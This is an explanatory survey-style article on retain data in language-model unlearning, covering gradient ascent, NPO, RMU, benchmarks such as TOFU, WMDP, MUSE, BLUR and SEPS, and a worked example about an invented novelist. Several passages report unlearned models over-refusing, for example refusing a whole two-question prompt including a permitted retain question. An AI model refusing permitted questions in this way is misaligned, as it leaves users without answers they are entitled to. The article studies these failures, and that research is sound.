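# Retain data in machine unlearning for language models: non-sensitive examples and benign responses to sensitive questions

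## Forget data, retain data and the four kinds of question-answer pair

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops producing chosen material while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. In a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that material might be one person's private details, the text of a novel or the steps for making a toxin. Most methods need a forget set, which holds examples whose content the model should no longer produce, and a retain set, which holds examples on which its behaviour should not change. The retain set stands in for everything else the model can do.

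A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a small dataset, often of questions and answers. Unlearning is mostly done by fine-tuning too. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a field dominated by methods that fine-tune a model on a forget set and a retain set together.

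### Reasons to unlearn, and the cost of retraining

Research on unlearning began as a response to privacy law, before language models were its main concern. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists this among the most frequently exercised rights. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a private individual who appears in only one Wikipedia article, but about whom a model can still answer questions. Copyright holders have added to the pressure, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. For hazardous knowledge, the developer instead wants to remove an ability, such as helping someone to build a weapon, and may have no list of training documents that corresponds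 to it.

The cleanest way to remove the influence of unwanted documents is to delete them and retrain the model. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard, but it takes a great deal of computation and needs the entire training set. In SISA, a variant that takes less computation, the developer splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that retraining can restart from a copy that was not trained on the unwanted data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that SISA does not help with a model whose training is already complete.

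The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, reports in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that developers mainly argued that retraining a model to erase personal data would be impractical or infeasible, and proposed filtering its output instead. Civil-society respondents said that developers who cannot uphold people's information rights are acting unlawfully. The EDPB concedes in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, according to the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026).

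### The retain-only model

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on short biographies of invented authors, as in TOFU. One author is Oda Brekke, a crime novelist born in Bergen, whose father was a locksmith and whose mother taught chemistry. The developer must now make the model forget her father's profession and nothing else.

Under the strict definition, unlearning should produce the model that would have resulted from training without that fact. Let $D$ be the training data and $D_f$ the forget set. The retain set $D_r$ is the rest of $D$, and a retain-only model is one trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield slightly different models, so Yoon and colleagues state the requirement in terms of distributions. Unlearning is exact if the models it yields have the same distribution as retain-only models, and approximate if the distance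 between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet one of these standards, and call other methods suppression, editing or alignment.

Nobody has a retain-only version of a commercial model to compare with. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers instead train a reference model on a benchmark's small retain split, which is practical when there are only a few thousand invented facts.

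A retain-only model was not trained on the fact about Brekke's father, but when asked about him it may guess rather than refuse. It may even guess correctly if the remaining biographies mention that her plots depend on picked locks. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a mixed-evidence case in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* and prove a simple bound for it. If the retain-only model gives a probability of 0.2 to answers that name a locksmith, and the unlearned model gives them only 0.01, the two models differ by at least 0.19 in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. Brekke would presumably be content with 0.01, but it is an error by the retraining standard.

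Researchers have not agreed on which of these standards to use, and some work uses both. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful and harmless questions about the same subjects, has a retain-only reference model and a second reference model that is also trained to refuse the harmful questions.

### The training objective

Most fine-tuning methods minimise a sum of two losses. In the notation of Liu and colleagues:

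$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the whole expression as small as possible. $x$ is an input, such as a question, $y$ is its normal answer, and $y_f$ is the response the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know". $\ell$ is the prediction loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the set named beneath it. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss, and a developer with no retain data sets it to zero.

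Many methods specify no desired response and only make the original answer less likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the objective as $-\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the model's error on the forget set and the minus sign makes training increase it. Gradient ascent is the simplest such method. The error is a negative logarithm, which grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so the optimiser can keep lowering the total long after "locksmith" has become very unlikely. These updates also change the parameters that produce the model's other answers. Liu and colleagues describe gradient ascent on its own as sensitive to its settings and liable to catastrophic collapse. The retain term, $\lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, penalises a step that ruins the answer about Brekke's birthplace,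 provided that the birthplace is in the retain set.

### A training signal and a test

Retain data is used in both training and evaluation. In training, it supplies the second loss. *CURaTE* (2026) describes it as a regulariser made of representative examples of the knowledge to preserve, and lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples in its experiments on four benchmarks. In evaluation, a tester asks the model the retain questions after unlearning and scores its replies. Benchmarks often combine these scores into one figure, called model utility.

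*BLUR* (2025) distinguishes the retain data used for training, $D_r$, from the retain queries used for testing, $Q_r$, and the two can differ greatly. For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) follows the usual practice of training on WikiText, which is encyclopedia text. For the same benchmark, *BLUR* describes retain queries that are general-knowledge questions from exams such as MMLU.

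Another problem arises when the test questions are the same as the training examples. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used NPO, a method that penalises the original answers, to make a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. The model's score on the retain questions used in training rose from 27.7 to 76.5, but its score on new questions about similarly close topics fell from 36.0 to 20.8. Training had evidently taught the model the retain answers without protecting its knowledge of the subjects they came from, and a tester who reused the training questions would have reported an improvement.

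### Four kinds of pair

Two yes-or-no questions sort any question-answer pair in this field. Does the question ask for the forgotten content? Does the response disclose it? A question that asks for the content, so that the original model's answer would give it away, is a sensitive question. In Brekke's case the combinations look like this:

| | Response discloses the profession | Response does not disclose it |
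|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive question** | *Forget pair.* Asked what Brekke's father did for a living, the model answers that he was a locksmith. | *Benign response.* Asked the same thing, the model says that it does not know. |
| **Question that is not sensitive** | *Leaking pair.* Asked where the idea for her first novel came from, the model mentions afternoons in her father's locksmith's shop. | *Non-sensitive pair.* Asked where she was born, the model answers Bergen. |

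The developer starts from the forget pair. If the model still discloses the profession when someone rewords the question, the result is under-forgetting. A related worry is suppression, where the model no longer outputs the fact but the fact can still be recovered from it. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little further fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten information.

A benign response can be a refusal, a substitute answer or an answer with the sensitive part left out. *ReLearn* (2025), which generates such responses as training data, requires them to fit the question, contain none of the original sensitive content and introduce no new sensitive content. The answer that Brekke's father "worked in a small trade" would probably meet these requirements. The answer that he was a baker also discloses nothing, but it is false, and Liu and colleagues warn that such substitutes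 make it harder to distinguish a legitimate response from a hallucination.

In the objective above, the benign response appears as $y_f$ in the forget term. The forget and retain terms in this objective have the same form, since each lowers the prediction loss on a desired answer. Moving the pair "father's job, I don't know" from one set to the other therefore mainly changes its weight. Whether a paper counts benign responses as forget data or retain data is partly a choice of label.

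The non-sensitive pair is retain data in the ordinary sense. Some non-sensitive questions are much closer to the forgotten fact than others. A question about what Brekke's mother taught is a neighbour question because it shares the subject, and a question about what some other novelist's father did is also one because it shares the sentence form. A model that can no longer answer these questions has over-forgotten. If it declines to answer them, it is over-refusing, whether or not it still has the knowledge.

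The leaking pair is awkward to handle because nothing in its question indicates that the answer will disclose forgotten content. Any such disclosure in a model's output counts as leakage. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, assigns pairs to the retain set based on whether the question is private. Under that rule, the pair about Brekke's first novel would count as retain data, and the retain loss would train the model to keep mentioning the locksmith's shop. Questions that ask for the fact indirectly, without naming its subject, are borderline examples of this case.

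When judging a response, *Decouple to Forget* (2026) treats as sensitive only what the answer adds to the question. If someone asks whether having a locksmith for a father shaped Brekke's plots, the question already contains the father's profession, so a reply that repeats it adds no sensitive attribute. One could object that the reply still confirms the fact, which might matter a good deal for a real person.

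This grid is a way to sort the literature, not a standard taxonomy. Papers use "retain" in several senses, so two that report good retention can mean different things. Qiu and colleagues define the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set. In *ConceptGuard*, it consists of 2,583 harmless pairs about the same 68 dual-use concepts as the harmful pairs. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) defines a "retention scope" of knowledge that the model should keep about the subject of an unlearning request, and puts unrelated knowledge in a separate category called "otherwise". RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, has no retain set, so *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* built one from Wikipedia passages about other people.

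### What a retain set leaves out

Every usable retain set is a sample, because the full set would be everything outside the forget set, and nobody can write that down. This is central to the argument of Peleg and colleagues, who say that a developer can list the few facts to forget, whereas the knowledge to keep "cannot be enumerated". Cong and colleagues describe benchmark data in general as sparse observations of a far larger space of possible questions.

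The objective contains no term for a question outside the sample. The model may still answer that question as well as before, because it generalises from the retain examples it does see, but nothing in training guarantees this. Peleg and colleagues asked a model which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model answered correctly. After unlearning with a dataset in which the word occurred only in the forget set, the model gave a wrong answer or gibberish under five of six methods. The spelling question has nothing to do with the Challenger disaster, and few developers would probably think to include it in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set in this sense defines the effective forget set, because the examples chosen for keeping help determine how far the forgetting spreads.

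More retain data helps only if it covers the answers the model might otherwise stop giving. *CURaTE* points out that collecting enough good data takes time, which delays the response to a deletion request. A developer might try to preserve what the model knows about Brekke with twenty questions about her books and prizes. The model might then refuse to say what her mother taught, because the training loss never included that answer. The utility score won't reflect this refusal unless a tester asks about her mother.

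## 2022 to mid-2024: retain data as ordinary non-sensitive examples

Researchers first used retain data to test language models after unlearning, and only later trained on it. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues trained their models only on the passages they wanted to remove. They then ran thirteen ordinary benchmarks, on tasks such as science questions and conversation, to find out what else the models had lost.

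### Gradient ascent

Jang and colleagues worked with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and with 200-token passages that are fairly easy to extract from them. For a passage of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise it fastest. Ordinary training moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient, which makes the passage a little less likely, and then repeats the step.

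Jang and colleagues stopped unlearning when the model could recite the passages no better than text it had never seen. They measured this by the share of tokens it predicted correctly and by how many of a passage's ten-token runs it reproduced from the opening words. After the largest model forgot 32 passages, its average accuracy on nine of the benchmarks had fallen only from 52.3% to 51.9%. In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 39.9% and the conversation score from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial damage to models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost none. The damage also depended on the kind of text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, forgetting eight passages of company email lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5.

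These models survived largely because training stopped early. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyze longer training using a simple classifier that scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. If the unwanted answer has probability $p$, a step of gradient ascent lowers its score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so the steps are largest when the model has already stopped giving the answer. They prove that, with two possible answers and under some conditions on the data, the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps.

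This drift soon ruins a language model. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the model's scores on other questions quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. In the smallest task, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got worse. A developer could in principle stop training at the best step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurs.

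### Gradient difference and the KL penalty

By 2023 some researchers were adding ordinary examples to the training itself. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) combines gradient ascent on harmful answers with two other losses. One trains the model to answer harmful questions with random outputs, and the other keeps its behaviour on normal data close to that of the original model. One experiment took its normal data from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions and has the same question-and-answer format as the harmful data.

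Gradient difference is the simplest method with a retain loss. It minimises the objective from the previous section, $-\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, with $\lambda = 1$. Maini and colleagues included it among four baseline methods for TOFU. Each time training uses a forget pair, it also draws a retain pair at random. Training uses few of the retain pairs because Maini and colleagues limited computation in proportion to the size of the forget set. In their smallest task, training goes through 40 forget pairs five times, so it uses at most 200 of the 3,960 retain pairs.

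The forget loss in this sum still has no lower limit. Maini and colleagues saw a model trained with gradient difference first lose much of its general ability, then regain some of it while the forgetting got worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding a retain loss to gradient ascent did not prevent the eventual collapse.

A KL penalty replaces the ordinary retain loss with a comparison to the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters, the objective becomes

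$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = -\mathcal{L}_f + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

with the comparison made at each token of the retain text. On the question of where Brekke was born, an ordinary retain loss raises the probability of "Bergen". The KL penalty keeps the probability of every possible next token near its original value, including the small probability of "Oslo". It therefore cannot teach the model the retain answers better than the original knew them, as an ordinary loss can. It also requires running the original model alongside the new one during training.

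### TOFU and its two scores

TOFU, released in January 2024, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 pairs for each author from assigned details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark's fine-tuning data. The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 and 20 authors, which are 1%, 5% and 10% of the data.

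All the pairs about a forgotten author go into the forget set. A developer who followed this design would delete Brekke's birthplace and books along with her father's profession. Maini and colleagues leave removing a single fact about a person to future work.

They test what the model has kept at three distances from the forgotten authors. The nearest test uses the other invented authors, the next uses real authors, and the furthest uses general facts about the world. Each has three measures:

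- **Probability.** For the invented authors, this is $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, adjusted for the answer's length in tokens, $|a|$. The other two tests are multiple-choice, and the measure is the probability of the correct option divided by the total for all options.
- **ROUGE-L recall.** This is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the model's own answer.
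- **Truth ratio.** This compares false answers with a true one, as follows.

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, and $A$ is a set of five false answers in a similar form. The rewording matters because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of one exact phrasing. If the model gives the reworded answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the false ones average 0.12, the ratio is 0.2. For the utility score, Maini and colleagues convert the ratio to $\max(0,\,1-R_{\text{truth}})$, so higher is better.

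Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so one very low value lowers it sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model. The test uses each model's truth ratios for every question in the forget set and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A higher p-value is better, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

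This threshold is easier to pass in the smaller tasks. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, a comparison on 40 questions passes if the largest gap is below about 0.30. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues sample, the gap must be below about 0.11. Some of the apparent difficulty of forgetting more authors therefore comes from the larger sample size.

### Results on TOFU, and negative preference optimisation

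None of the four baselines worked well. In the 1% task, Llama-2-7B never reached a forget quality above 0.01, and the smaller Phi-1.5 stayed below 0.001. In the larger tasks, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. Some produced gibberish on all four sets of questions after two passes through the forget set, even when training included retain data. One model trained with the KL penalty ended a reply about a forgotten author's literary career with "running running running".

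The damage was greater for text closer to the forget set. With gradient difference in the 5% task, ROUGE scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts, even though only the first of these groups was in the retain set. Maini and colleagues concluded that text close in meaning to the forget set would probably make good retain data, but expected it to be hard to find outside a benchmark.

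Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. It changes the forget loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the original answer and $\beta$ is a positive setting, often 0.1. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so it has a lower limit. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer's probability falls. If each of an answer's 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, the weight is about 0.02. In the two-answer model, the distance from the original parameters then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

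With a retain loss added, NPO was the only method to pass 0.05 in the 10% task while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues then varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then fell. Their explanation is that the retain examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a retain-only model does.

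A check by Maini and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning with the retain-only model for the 10% task, and the p-value was 0.003. The base model had not been trained on any of the fictitious authors and still failed the test, presumably because it had not learned the style of the answers. In TOFU the retain set shares that style exactly, so it is more helpful than the text a developer would usually have.

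### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. The published version has 3,668 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Training does not use these questions. The forget set consists of biology papers and passages from GitHub, and the retain set is WikiText.

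Their method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. In the form that *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. Training moves the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target. It keeps the activations on WikiText close to those of the original model, much as a KL penalty does for output probabilities. Both losses are squared distances, which cannot fall below zero, so the forget loss has a natural stopping point.

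The first version of the method, CUT, used a more elaborate target, based on the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it. According to the project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, RMU performs similarly. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method from *Large Language Model Unlearning* did far worse on the same model. It left biology accuracy at 59.5%, while lowering MMLU accuracy to 45.2% and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

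CUT preserved MMLU scores in college biology and computer science, but scores in virology and computer security dropped greatly. The MMLU average obscures these losses because it covers 57 subjects. If the subjects count equally, a 25-point fall in one lowers the average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues linked the losses to their use of WikiText as retain data, which gives the method no indication of where hazardous virology ends and introductory virology begins. They had collected retain sets on biology and cybersecurity, but CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They thought similar text might make the model relearn what it was supposed to forget. Later researchers criticised retain data this different from the forget text and built questions closer to it.

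### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced short invented answers with long real texts. Its News part divides BBC articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a set that the model never sees. Its Books part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about their fictional world as the retain set, because the developer wants the model to keep its knowledge of that world while losing the novels' text.

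The benchmark has six criteria. The model should neither recite the forgotten text nor answer questions about it, and nobody should be able to tell that it once trained on that text. It should still answer questions about the retain set, and it should cope with larger forget sets and with repeated requests. Lee and colleagues score both recitation and question answering with ROUGE. They gave the unlearning methods the following News scores, here with the retain loss or KL penalty listed separately:

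| Method | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retain-only model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
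| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

Without retain data, both methods destroyed the model, so their perfect forgetting scores mean little. NPO's slower divergence did not prevent this. Lee and colleagues stopped training at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which the score on retained articles fell below the retain-only model's, but by then that score was already zero for both methods.

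Adding retain data preserved much of the model's ability, but also much of what the model was meant to forget. The KL penalty preserved more than the retain loss did in the last column, but allowed more recitation. No method came close to the retain-only model on both sets of questions. Utility fell further when Lee and colleagues made the forget set about four times larger, and when they split it into four successive requests.

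### The same benchmarks in 2026

Newer methods do considerably better on some of these tests. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) presents PINT, which makes the activations that predict a forgotten token statistically independent of that token. PINT uses RMU's retain term but applies it at the model's final layer. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, PINT reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%.

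Shkabrii and colleagues also compared PINT with six older methods, trying about 2,400 settings. They scored each method's trade-off with a number that reaches 1 if the method forgets enough without losing any utility. PINT averaged 0.95 over eight tasks, and the best older method averaged 0.90. On MUSE News, though, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retain-only model.

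NPO and another method scored higher than the original model on TOFU's utility test because they had trained on retain answers that are also in the test. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) avoids this overlap by holding out 400 retain pairs for evaluation.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) changes how training uses the retain set. It trains on retain data for several steps before each forgetting step, and increases the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a limit. Its forget loss stops acting on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. On MUSE Books, its combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.818, compared with 0.753 for the best older method.

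### A question to forget or a question to keep

Ordinary retain examples mainly protect against the failures in the MUSE table and the early TOFU outputs, where a model loses fluency and general knowledge along with the forgotten text. They work reasonably well even when they have little to do with the forget set, as when WikiText helped preserve Zephyr's knowledge of college biology.

All three benchmarks depend on the developer being able to sort each question or text into either the forget set or the retain set. TOFU divides the data by author, MUSE News divides it by article, and WMDP separates hazardous papers from an encyclopedia. None of the retain sets contains a sensitive question with an acceptable answer. One TOFU baseline trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about forgotten authors, an approach that later work developed much further, but Maini and colleagues treat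 those pairs as forget data.

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU do not specify how a model should reply to a sensitive question. If someone asks what Brekke's father did for a living, the model may name another profession, refuse, or repeat one word indefinitely. TOFU's scores barely distinguish these outcomes. Model utility leaves out the forget set, and forget quality depends on the probabilities of answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, so neither score measures the reply a user would see.

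## Late 2024 to 2026: retain questions closer to the forgotten material

By mid-2024 the better unlearning methods scored well on retain questions, but most of those questions had little to do with the forgotten material. In October 2024, Thaker, Hu and colleagues showed in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* how much the scores depended on the questions' distance from that material. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested models on one set of sensitive questions and a separate set of retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

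### The answer-swap test

WMDP's retain questions come from MMLU and have four options each. Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in the biology papers WMDP uses as its forget set. They removed 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option might have been correct.

The change should, if anything, make a question slightly easier, because the new option is usually absurd. The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally scored higher on the altered questions. After unlearning with RMU, the same model lost 28 percentage points across MMLU and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to guessing. A model trained with a variant of RMU that adds training against deliberate disturbances to the activations did worse than guessing in every subject group reported.

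Without the control on the original model, the drop could have been ordinary sensitivity to small changes in wording, which language models often show. A single frequent term from the hazardous text is apparently enough to make RMU disrupt the model's activations, even in an algebra question. The retain data could not have prevented this because WikiText dates from 2016, before the virus was named, so no retain passage contained the term in a harmless setting.

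Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated the test for their benchmark BLUR, replacing one wrong option with a random term from a long list extracted from the forget set. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy for gradient ascent, two versions of NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points, mostly upwards. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods had made the forgotten terms so improbable that the altered option was easier to reject. The answer swap therefore exposes a weakness of RMU more than a general one. RMU may have lost less accuracy than in the earlier test because many terms on the list are presumably rarer in the forget set than "SARS-CoV-2".

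Thaker and colleagues also showed that a program can easily separate TOFU's sensitive questions from its retain questions. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the sensitive questions and none of the retain questions. It would fail on questions that describe an author without naming them, such as one about "the crime novelist from Bergen whose father made locks".

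ECO, a published method, had the same problem by accident. It trains a classifier to recognise sensitive questions and then corrupts the model's numerical representation of them. On WMDP, the classifier relied on the word "college" in a header that the testing software adds to each question, because many MMLU subjects have names like "college biology" and no WMDP subject does. Without the header, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

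### Two questions in one prompt

Real users mix questions about forgotten and retained material. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. The retain-only model made up a vague reply about the first author and named the second correctly. One TOFU baseline, which uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, refused the whole prompt, including the question about the retained author. ECO answered both questions correctly, which disclosed the forgotten author's name.

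Across the full set of pairs, both methods scored much lower on retain questions than when the same questions appeared alone. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, although they were lower to begin with.

BLUR extends this to four benchmarks. It has 400 combined prompts for TOFU, 200 for a benchmark on forgetting Harry Potter and 1,702 for RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, as well as a set for WMDP. Hu and colleagues chose retain questions on distant subjects, such as other fantasy series or college astronomy, so the sensitive question is the only thing that brings the prompt close to the forgotten material. They took the original model's answer to each retain question alone and measured how much of its wording, in order, reappeared in the unlearned model's reply. The first number in each cell is for the retain question alone and the second is for the combined prompt:

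| Method | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.11 |

Scores fell by half or more everywhere, but Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's score on the combined prompts as a control. That score would not have been perfect. In one printed example, the original model states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone, and begins quite differently when the prompt also contains a question about cloning norovirus. Some of the fall in the table therefore comes from asking two questions at once.

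Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, provide the missing comparison by also testing prompts with two retain questions. Their main measure, the separability score, comes from prompts that contain one retain question and one sensitive question, in both orders:

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\, 0)$$

RIS is the average score of the model's answers to the retain questions, and FIS is the average for the sensitive questions. Both measure how well the answers match the original content. Separability is RIS minus FIS, so a model with a RIS of 0.8 and a FIS of 0.3 has a separability of 0.5. A model that answers everything and a model that answers nothing both have a separability of about zero.

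In TOFU's 1% task, the ten existing methods tested had separability scores between 0.02 and 0.28. One of them trains the model towards a uniform distribution over next tokens on the forget set. It did well when each question appeared alone, with a utility of 0.72 and a forgetting score of 0.97, but its separability was 0.04. The best method scored 0.28, and this fell to 0.15 in the two larger tasks.

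The prompts with two retain questions show that these low scores have two causes. For methods that only suppress the original answer, unlearning causes the loss: a sensitive question in the prompt lowered the score on the retain question to about the level of a sensitive question asked alone. Methods that train the model to reply "I don't know" often failed on the second question even when both were retain questions. They also answered the first of two sensitive questions more accurately than one asked alone. These methods had trained only on prompts with one question, so part of their failure is unrelated to how close the questions are.

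Jeung and colleagues then trained on mixed prompts. Their refusal version pairs a retain question with a sensitive one, in both orders, and trains the model to answer the retain question normally and the sensitive one with "I don't know". Its separability in the 1% task was 0.55. A version that trains towards the uniform distribution reached 0.18 and had trouble when the sensitive question came first. Training on mixed prompts should raise a score based on them, so it is more informative that both versions still separated the questions in prompts with up to four of each kind, which they had not trained on. Their scores on single questions were slightly lower than those of some other methods.

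### Entity, domain and sentence-form neighbours

A retain question can also be close to the forget set in itself. Researchers have proposed three kinds of such neighbour questions, mostly for tasks where the model must forget everything about a person. Suppose that the developer wants to remove Oda Brekke entirely, including her date of birth:

- **Entity neighbours** are questions about people or things directly connected to her, such as her editor or the city of Bergen.
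- **Domain neighbours** are questions about people in the same line of work, such as another crime novelist. TOFU's retained authors are of this kind.
- **Sentence-form neighbours** have the same structure as a sensitive question but may be about anyone. If the forget set asks when Brekke was born, a question about when some composer was born is a sentence-form neighbour.

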